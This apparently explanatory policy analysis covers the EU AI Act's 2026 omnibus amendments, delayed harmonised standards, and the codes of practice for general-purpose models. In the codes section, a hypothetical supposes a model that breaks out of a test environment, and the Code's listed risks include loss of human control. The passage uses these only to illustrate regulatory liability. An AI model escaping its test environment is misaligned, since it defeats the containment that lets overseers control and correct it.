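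Parliament and the Council kept the registration but deleted two of the nine entries on the form: the provider's summary of why it considers the system not high-risk, and the list of countries where it sells the system. The provider still has to name the legal condition it relies on. This loosens the duty much less than the proposal, which would have let a company declare its own product exempt without anyone outside the company knowing. Without the database, an authority would have to guess which companies to ask for a file. But a journalist or researcher will learn less from an entry than under the 2024 text.

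The legislators also pulled back on sensitive data, the "special categories" of EU data protection law, which include ethnicity, health and political opinions. A company often can't tell whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group unless it knows who belongs to that group. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias where "strictly necessary". The proposal extended this permission to deployers and to all AI systems and models. It also lowered the test to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for those newly covered. Abreu Advogados reports that the EDPB and EDPS asked the legislators to reinstate "strictly necessary" and to limit the wider permission to sufficiently serious cases of bias.

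The new Article 4a covers the wider group but holds everyone to the strict test. Those newly covered may use sensitive data only to address bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. A company must first show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must then secure the sensitive data, delete it afterwards and record why it was needed. A bank can now use such data to check a credit-scoring tool it bought for bias, which previously only the seller could do. But the bank may not pass the data to the seller, so the seller may have to correct a bias without seeing all the evidence for it.

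Article 4a widens a permission but leaves companies' duties unchanged. More firms will hold data that could hurt people if it leaked, and more will be able to find discrimination, but the article does not require the newly permitted firms to look for it.

### The new bans

Parliament and the Council added the bans on sexual images and on child sexual abuse material to a proposal that contained no new prohibitions. The ban on sexual images also covers video and audio, but only realistic depictions of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

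A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the rule if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", which users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban therefore extends well beyond "nudification" apps. An ordinary image generator that undresses a photographed person whenever the user rephrases the request could break the rule if its only protection is a list of forbidden words. Recital 12 lists stronger measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on how the provider distributes the system, which matters for openly released models that the provider can't recall.

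Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Private users are not deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is a matter for criminal law, while the AI Act applies to the company behind the tool. That company can be fined up to EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover, the highest maximum in the Act.

### Stronger supervision

The omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of the systems it supervises. It also extends that supervision to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For systems built on a corporate group's own model, there are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

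The European Commission had planned to define the AI Office's powers over these systems later, in implementing acts, but the legislators wrote them into the regulation itself, as Articles 75a to 75d. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, make a company's promises binding, and impose fines. It can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum is about EUR 1.4 million a day.

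Central supervision suits companies that operate in all 27 member states, and a small national authority would struggle to investigate such a company alone. The drawback is that enforcement now depends on the AI Office's priorities. A national authority that suspects a breach can only ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. The Commission estimated that the new work would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed from existing staff. The regulation requires "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't guarantee the funding.

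A less noticed change tightens the duties of suppliers. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to screen job applicants, it becomes the provider. The original provider must then give it technical documentation, tell it about known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing. The written agreements that suppliers of high-risk components must sign now expressly cover AI models. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover. An original provider can still avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many will probably do so in their terms of service.

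### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The table compares the main clauses. The last column gives the direction of each change from the 2024 Act to the enacted text, ignoring changes to dates.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Enacted law | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Authorities encourage companies, which have no duty | Companies must support literacy but need not guarantee a level | Loosens |
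| Small mid-caps | Same privileges as SMEs on documentation and fines | Simplified documentation, lower fine caps except for the bans | Loosens |
| Safety component | No change | Defined by intended purpose, with the failure test kept | Mostly clarifies |
| Products assessed only for non-safety risks | No change | No longer high-risk | Loosens |
| Machinery | No change | Moved to the Machinery Regulation | Loosens for deployers, open for providers |
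| Overlap with product law (Article 2(13)) | No such power | Commission must specify which duties companies may limit | Loosens, by an amount still open |
| Systems that providers classify as not high-risk | No registration | Registration with two fewer entries | Loosens slightly |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | More users, "necessary" | More users, "strictly necessary" | Widens a permission |
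| Intimate images and child abuse material | No ban | Banned | Tightens |
| AI Office's role over systems | Wider, with powers defined later | Wider, with powers in the text | Tightens |
| Cooperation by suppliers (Article 25) | No change | More detailed, with fines | Tightens |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No change | May refer to an existing data protection assessment | Clarifies |
| Access to company files for rights bodies, such as equality authorities | Through the market surveillance authority | The same, without undue delay | Adds a step and a duty to help |
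| Testing outside the laboratory before sale | Extended to AI in products | Extended, with national frameworks for Section B products | Loosens, with safeguards |

A company that planned from the Commission's proposal would have expected too much relief from some duties and too little from others. Parliament and the Council restored much of what the Commission wanted to remove on literacy, registration and sensitive data, and these safeguards mainly protect people whom AI systems judge or profile. Most of the concessions that the proposal didn't contain went to manufacturers of machinery and other physical products.

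### Does simplification leave protection intact?

Recital 2 of the omnibus refers to measures that ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". The claim that protection is not reduced rests on several premises, and the evidence for them varies.

The changes probably save money, but the Commission estimated the savings from its proposal, which would have ended the literacy duty for companies and the registration of self-exempted systems. The enacted law does neither, and it contains concessions for products that the Commission had not costed. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the law will save.

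Another premise is that the deleted rules protected nobody. This is convincing where the rules duplicated others. If a high-risk system already meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, proving this again under the AI Act adds little. It also makes sense to let a public body reuse its data protection assessment when it assesses the effect on fundamental rights. The premise is weaker for the deleted summary of why a provider considers its system not high-risk, because outsiders could have checked it. It is also weaker for the caps on fines, because high fines protect people by deterring breaches.

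Another premise is that when a duty moves to another law, that law will provide equal protection. The text requires this for machinery and under Article 2(13). Whether that happens depends on delegated acts that the Commission must write and on its judgement of what is equivalent. Parliament and the Council can block an act that goes too far, but they can't rewrite it.

The enacted law moved machinery out of the main regime and narrowed the product category, despite the Commission's assurance that the range of regulated systems would stay the same.

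A defender of simplification could answer that protection depends on what companies do rather than on the wording of the law, so people may be better off under a modest duty that companies understand and carry out than under a strict one they ignore. This is plausible for AI literacy, because nobody could say precisely what a "sufficient level" was. Testing it would require compliance rates from before and after the change, but the authorities' enforcement powers began only in August 2026, after the legislature had rewritten the duty.

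The claim is true for the duplicated paperwork but false for the lower fine caps. Nobody can judge it yet for machinery or Article 2(13). Supporters of the omnibus can fairly add that the new bans and the AI Office's powers raise protection, but those benefit different people from the ones who lose safeguards. A ban on fake nudes, for example, doesn't protect a worker beside an AI-guided machine.

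### Criticism of the procedure

In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported the aim of reducing burdens but insisted that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights, as Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (2026). The legislators adopted the opinion's test for sensitive data and, in a weaker form, its advice on literacy. The two bodies' request to keep delays short had less success.

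The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a stronger criticism of how the Commission prepares such packages. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), issued in November 2025, six days after the Commission presented the AI omnibus, found maladministration in the preparation of three other proposals, on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had called these proposals urgent and skipped the impact assessments and public consultations that its own rules normally require. Those rules didn't define urgency, so in the Ombudsman's view almost anything could qualify. In the sustainability case, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. In the farm case, according to the complainants, the paper setting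 out the evidence appeared seven months after legislators adopted the law.

The Commission replied that its rules are not legally binding and allow exemptions, and that it had objective reasons to hurry. In February 2026 it agreed to consider clearer criteria for urgency, to record and explain exemptions, and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. A communication in April listed "political context" as a possible ground for urgency. The European Ombudsman closed the cases in June with the *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which welcomed the constructive reply but called that ground too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the norm. Anjinho also doubted that three months was fast enough, since legislators sometimes finish a law within a few months.

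These findings do not cover the AI omnibus, and some would not apply to it, because the Commission published a staff analysis alongside the proposal and did not cite urgency as its reason for skipping an impact assessment. One criticism does apply. The Ombudsman wanted people to be able to comment on worked-out options, but the Commission's last general call for evidence on its digital package closed on 14 October 2025, five weeks before the text appeared. The Commission also plans to treat "targeted initiatives", which leave a law's objectives largely unchanged, differently from major ones. It would probably class a package like the AI omnibus as targeted, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell what lighter treatment this would bring.

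The changes for machinery, safety components and Article 2(13) came after the Commission's consultations and staff analysis. According to *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, an overview by the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, Parliament and the Council can order their own assessments of major amendments, but by the final stage of negotiations it was too late for a proper one. The technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE also objected to the haste. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), it asked the legislators to deal with the deadline first and then properly assess whether the Act works in practice. Splitting the package would have allowed more scrutiny of the amendments to the duties, but it would also have delayed the new bans, which applied within six months of Parliament's vote.

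### The omnibus on data law

On the day it proposed the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed a second one to amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on electronic privacy, and laws on data sharing and cybersecurity. Parliament and the Council were both still negotiating the second omnibus when Parliament approved the AI omnibus in mid-June 2026, according to Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank. It warned against letting poorly designed simplification become a means of deregulation.

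The most disputed change is a narrower definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS raised serious concerns about the proposal (SCL, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and urged legislators not to adopt the new definition (LexisNexis, *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*). They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act when data stops being personal after a company replaces names with codes.

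The outcome will affect how the AI Act applies without changing its text. The strict test in Article 4a applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition of that term would let companies use some information about ethnicity or health without meeting the test's conditions.

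## Missing standards, guidance and authorities

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure. Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. This only works if those bodies finish in time. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI. The guidelines and national authorities that companies need were also late.

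### From a general duty to a test

To find out whether a CV-sorting tool is accurate enough, an engineer has to decide which errors to count, which data to test on and how many errors are too many. Suppose a standard required providers to show, with 95% confidence, that their tool wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of qualified applicants. One provider tests its tool on 500 qualified applicants, and the tool rejects 15 of them, or 3%. At 95% confidence, this result rules out a true error rate above about 4.6%, so the provider passes. Another provider's tool rejects 3 of 100 qualified applicants, which is also 3%, but the smaller test rules out only true rates above about 7.6%, so this provider fails. The 5% limit alone therefore does not determine how strict the standard is.

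The European Commission's reply and its European Commission page of questions and answers on standardisation describe how a text of this kind gains legal effect:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write standards. For high-risk AI it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
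2. A technical committee drafts the text. The AI committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021, and its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers, without drafting or voting.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment.
4. The national standards bodies vote on the final text, though they can skip this vote if the enquiry went well.
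5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and against its own request. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
6. The Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity, so if a provider follows the standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to prove a breach. An annex to each standard lists which clauses match which parts of the Act, and the presumption covers only those parts. A national government or the European Parliament can still formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

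### Proof without a standard

A duty that already applies remains in force even if the standard for it is missing. The provider has to choose its own measure of accuracy, run its own tests and explain in its technical file why the result is appropriate. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, calls this route more complex and costly, and gives the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment as a precedent. Until the standard EN 18031 gained legal effect in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their own products.

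Under Article 43(1) of the AI Act, a provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, the provider must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to certify a system without harmonised standards to work from. They rebuilt the emotion recognition software from an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression, and assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version failed, partly because its data contained too little information on race and age for a fairness check. After they changed the data and corrected other faults, the system met the criteria. They concluded that the catalogue helped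 them build a better system but could not replace harmonised standards as proof of compliance.

The experiment covered only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and a research prototype is a poor guide to what a commercial provider would pay. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can do much of the useful work before any standard exists. But emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, so a company selling this system would have had to pay an outside assessor no matter how well it had tested the system.

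As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate work, and no suitable standard is expected soon. Following the specifications gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. Unlike with a standard, a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications.

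The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by the end of 2025, yet the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. One probable reason is that writing common specifications would require the same scarce experts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on standardisation in October 2026. These would clarify when it can use common specifications and let companies rely on interim texts. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the changes may come too late for December 2027.

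### How the timetable slipped

The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, a year before the legislature adopted the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, less than two years later. The Brussels Times reports that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission hopes to cut this to four. Even a four-year project begun in May 2023 would have ended in May 2027. When the legislature chose August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, the six-year average already suggested that the standards would be late.

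CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act and gave them until August. They missed that deadline too, according to Marcelin and Killmayer's updated timeline. At a committee meeting that November, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee. Leon Smith adds that JTC 21 is unusually large and varied for a European standards committee, which slows agreement, and that the Commission had requested standards in areas with no established practice.

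In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. Adopting an existing international standard instead was not always possible. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a popular standard for managing AI within an organisation, as proof of quality management under the Act, because the two differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by risk.

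In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, that would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

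Skipping the vote saves months but weakens the enquiry, because the standards bodies then deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group finds a loophole during the enquiry, the Commission may therefore cite the text with the loophole still in it. The decision also moved the drafting from open working groups to a few people, which is awkward for organisations that justify their role by consensus. The boards called the measure exceptional and temporary, and had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. The Commission supported it and promised to assess each draft before the enquiry, when faults are easier to correct.

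### The first standard

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should run the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard written to support the Act. The public enquiry on the draft ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The standard did not skip the formal vote, which closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms the approval that month. The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which the Official Journal published on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation.

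The legal effect of the citation is slightly uncertain. The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 request describe the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. Quality management is in Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote as if a standard could also give a presumption for Article 17. No court has had reason to decide this, because Article 17 does not apply until December 2027. In practice, a national authority would be unlikely to penalise a provider for relying on a standard that the Commission had cited for this purpose.

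EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation: 84 for the enquiry, 140 for revision and the vote, and 125 for publication, assessment and citation. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin. Drafts that skip the vote could move faster, and disputed ones could take longer. A citation in the final week would also do little for a provider that needs several months to adapt its product.

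Marcelin and Killmayer report that all the other requested standards were still in development in October 2026. The table shows the stage each had reached by December 2025, according to the ETUC newsletter.

| Subject | Article | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | In public enquiry (cited in October 2026) |
| Risk management | 9 | Experts reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider the text, draft due that month |
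| Data quality and bias | 10 | Working drafts due around the end of the year, more contributors needed for the dataset standard |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Full redraft after the Commission found faults |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft due that month, enquiry planned by February 2026 |

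If the drafts on human oversight and accuracy kept to their enquiry dates and then moved at the pace of EN 18286, they would be cited in January 2027, well before the new start date. The data quality standard looked least advanced, although providers of hiring or credit software need it as much as any other. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it points providers to the code of practice instead.

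### Guidelines, authorities and assessors

Before a company needs any of these standards, it has to know whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on this, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission held workshops to collect material on 10 to 12 December 2025, less than two months before the deadline. In mid-June 2026, the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft. The delay matters most for borderline products, such as software that summarises job applications without ranking them. Their providers could not tell whether to budget for full compliance or for a short registration form.

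The Commission also had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for the plan under which a provider monitors its system after sale. The omnibus replaced this with guidance, due in September 2027. Providers must still have a plan, but they may choose its form. This suits companies that already monitor their products under other laws. But authorities will receive plans in many formats, which makes a thin plan harder to spot.

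Each member state had to appoint its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, in recital 2 of the omnibus, EU legislators listed "delayed establishment" of national governance and conformity assessment among the causes of unexpectedly high compliance costs. The omnibus also gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

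Even if some member states have no working authority, the authority of any state where a company sells its system can investigate, so a firm that sells across the EU has to satisfy the best-prepared one. A firm that sells only in a country without a working authority runs little risk of inspection, and people assessed by its system have nowhere to complain under the Act.

A lack of assessors can keep a product off the market. A testing company becomes a notified body only after a national notifying authority has examined it and notified the Commission and the other member states. They then have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, or two months if it is not. This process cannot start in a country without a notifying authority. But a certificate from one member state is valid in all of them, so a French manufacturer can use a German assessor. The assessors' total capacity therefore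 matters more than how many countries have one.

Late standards make the shortage of assessors worse, because providers of biometric systems and makers of some products can then no longer do their own assessments. This extra demand would come when the number of assessors is lowest.

### Is a late standard neutral?

The delay in standards changes what companies do, even though it doesn't change their legal obligations. Following the standards is voluntary, and the requirements, which were published in July 2024, are binding without them.

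Without a standard, a careful provider pays more, since it must devise and defend its own tests. A careless provider runs less risk, because an authority that wants to penalise inaccurate hiring software has to persuade a court of what "appropriate" means with no agreed benchmark to cite. Small firms probably lose more than large ones, as draft standards are confidential until the enquiry and a large company is more likely to have an employee on the committee who has read them.

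The delay in finishing the standards helped persuade the legislature to postpone the duties. Finishing the standards will not end the exemption that the later cut-off gave to some systems.

Taking longer can be justified, because a cited standard has effect in all 27 member states, and a loophole in it would protect every provider that used the standard until the citation was withdrawn. When the Commission sent the cybersecurity draft back, it added months of delay but probably improved the text. But extra time only helps if the committee uses it to correct faults, and much of the delay seems to have come from a lack of people.

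### Who decides how strict the standards are

Critics argue that industry sets the real level of protection because companies dominate the committee. According to Euronews (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in a January 2025 report that JTC 21 had at least 13 members from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon, and that civil society made up 9% of the membership.

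The Commission answered with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both figures can be true, since the Commission counted a much broader group and "independent" may include consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders can't check either figure because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

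Headcounts are in any case a weak measure of influence. National bodies cast the votes, but the people who attend every meeting shape the text, and companies can pay staff to do that for years. The EU gives ETUC an average of EUR 366,000 a year for standards work in all fields, including AI. Other interests do have a real presence. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and a body representing small businesses leads the group that wrote EN 18286.

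The Commission's assessment also limits what industry can achieve. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, for example, even though companies already use it. But the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the Act's objectives. Where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level, several levels of strictness could qualify, and the committee chooses among them. The European Ombudsman made a similar point when opening an inquiry into the process, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

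The critics are therefore right that the committee has real power over how strict the requirements are, although the Commission can refuse a text that falls clearly short. It is harder to judge how companies have used that power. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so it is poor evidence, and the standards on accuracy, data and risk will be better. The related drafts on computer vision and language describe methods for measuring performance. If the accuracy standard also describes methods without setting minimum levels, each provider will in effect choose its own minimum.

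The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory in July 2025. The group relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group wanted the same openness during drafting, including published minutes and disclosure of the interests each expert represents.

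The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not cover drafts and minutes. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest extends to the drafting documents.

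In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews their work in substance, but encouraged it to press them for more transparency. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and it does not run the committees.

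The Commission's legal argument is sound as far as it goes, but the public gains the right to read a standard only once it has become law, when the period for influencing it is over. The public enquiry partly answers this objection, since anyone can comment on a draft before the bodies adopt it. But if a standard skips the formal vote, those comments will change only the next edition.

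## Codes of practice and the enforcement of model rules

The omnibus did not change the dates of the rules for general-purpose models, which apply directly to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Because there are no harmonised standards for these rules, how much they require depends largely on the code of practice, which independent experts drafted, and on what the AI Office does when a company falls short of it.

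### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 sets the duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must give its documentation to the AI Office on request, and must tell the firms that build on its model enough for them to meet their own duties. Its copyright policy must respect authors' and publishers' opt-outs from data mining, and its training summary must follow the AI Office's template.

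Companies that only adapt someone else's model rarely take on these duties. The European Commission treats them as providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations, which is also the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate risks to the EU that may stem from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and provide cybersecurity for both the model and the hardware it runs on. The article does not set an acceptable level of risk or a deadline for reporting incidents.

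### What the Code adds

The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and asks much more of a company than the article's text does. A signatory that develops a model with systemic risk goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess and control systemic risks, and has this ready at least two weeks before the model's release.
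2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
3. It evaluates the model, usually with the help of independent outside evaluators, and compares the results with risk tiers that it set in advance.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards or hold back the model.
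5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasoning, by the time of release.
6. After release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents within fixed periods. For a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the first report is due within five days.

The last step makes a vague duty checkable by specifying a five-day period. The third and fourth steps do this less well because the company defines its own tiers and its own limit of acceptable risk. Two signatories with equally dangerous models could therefore reach different decisions and both follow the Code. The AI Office can question a tier that looks too generous, but it must do so case by case.

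### What a signature does

Meta signed none of the code's chapters and xAI signed only the one on safety, so both must prove by other means that they meet the duties covered by the chapters they did not sign.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Signing a code therefore changes how a provider can prove compliance but not its legal duties. A signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the law, since the Commission can only fine it for breaching the Act. Nor does keeping every commitment guarantee that the Commission will agree the provider met Article 55.

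Suppose a signatory runs all the evaluations the Code calls for, but its model still breaks out of a test environment because the company thought an escape unlikely. The Code carries no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can ask directly whether the company had adequately assessed the risk, without having to rebut a presumption first. The company's adherence to the Code would still count in its favour, both as evidence of care and in setting any fine.

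### The 2026 amendment to Article 56

Under the 2024 text of Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The omnibus removed this power, so the Commission can still assess whether a code is adequate but can no longer approve it by implementing act. Recital 41, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, adds that codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

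The recital mostly restates the earlier position, and no signatory lost a protection it had. The 2024 Act already reserved the presumption for harmonised standards and allowed providers only to "rely on" a code. The Commission found the model code adequate in a non-binding opinion in August 2025 but did not go on to approve it.

Removing the approval power changes the law because a code can no longer gain a stronger status later. It is unclear what approval would have achieved. The phrase "general validity" also appears in the GDPR, where it extends a code across all member states without obliging any company to join. That is useful where 27 national authorities apply the same law and could disagree about a code. Only the Commission enforces the model rules, so companies could already have learned most of what its approval would show from its opinion, though approval might have carried more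 weight in court.

The amendment mostly restates the Code's existing status, and its practical effect on the model rules should be small. Industry could reasonably complain that it makes signing less attractive, since a company that accepts detailed commitments gets no legal certainty in return. But formal approval would have made it easier for a company to argue that following the Code was enough, even after the Code's methods had fallen behind the company's models. The amendment leaves the Commission freer to demand more than the Code does.

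### The code on marking AI-generated content

In 2026 the European Commission endorsed another code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which covers the Article 50 duties to mark synthetic output and label deepfakes. In August it published a first list of more than 180 signatories. The model code has fewer signatories because it concerns a few dozen developers, while Article 50 covers anyone who sells an image generator and many who publish its output.

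According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission has endorsed the code as an adequate way to support compliance, and businesses that do not sign it must be able to explain and document how their own measures meet Article 50. The position under the model code is similar, but national authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the Commission's endorsement does not bind them or the courts. An authority in one country could decide that a signatory's watermark is too easy to remove, while an authority in a neighbouring country accepts the same watermark.

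The 2024 text would also have let the Commission approve the marking code, under the procedure in Article 56(6), and "general validity" would have been more valuable for this code. Its signatories therefore probably lost more from the omnibus than OpenAI or Google did, although their loss has attracted less comment.

A code of practice cannot settle some of the hardest questions about marking. Chatbots need not identify themselves where it is "obvious" that the user is talking to a machine, and deepfakes in evidently satirical or artistic works face lighter rules. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Desara Dushi, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the idea of obviousness to the "average consumer" of EU consumer law and calls it vague. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, points out that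 a post that is obviously satire on one page may not be once someone reposts it elsewhere. A technical mark is more likely than context to stay with a file, unless someone removes it. The Commission has also designed three labelling icons, but their use is voluntary.

### Models released before August 2025

Older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This gives a model released in June 2025 two years to comply, while one released that September had to comply at once. Unlike the exemption for high-risk systems, the extra time ends for all older models, and no provision expressly ends it early if a model is redesigned.

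Whether an update to an old model keeps the extra time depends on what counts as the same model. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and that it remains the same model whatever the same provider later does to it. On that view, a company that released a model in early 2025 and has retrained it several times since could claim the extra time for the latest version, but not for a model from a new pre-training run. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has released an updated model or a new one. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to the duties and to document the reasons.

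The guidelines also spare providers of older models from retraining them or recovering records that would be disproportionately hard to find, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps. This is sensible, because providers cannot document in 2027 data choices that nobody recorded in 2022. The rule as a whole matters little for the most advanced models, since developers replace them within months. It matters more for older models with published weights, which other firms may keep using for years.

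### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), request corrective measures, including a recall (Article 93), and fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million (Article 101). It may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it may do so itself or through independent experts.

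Lawfare gives a lower maximum, of 1% or EUR 7.5 million, for refusing information or access. Article 101 contains no such tier and applies the same 3% ceiling to breaches of the rules, false or missing answers, refusal of access and failure to carry out a measure. A company that refuses to cooperate in order to hide a more serious breach therefore does not face a lower maximum fine.

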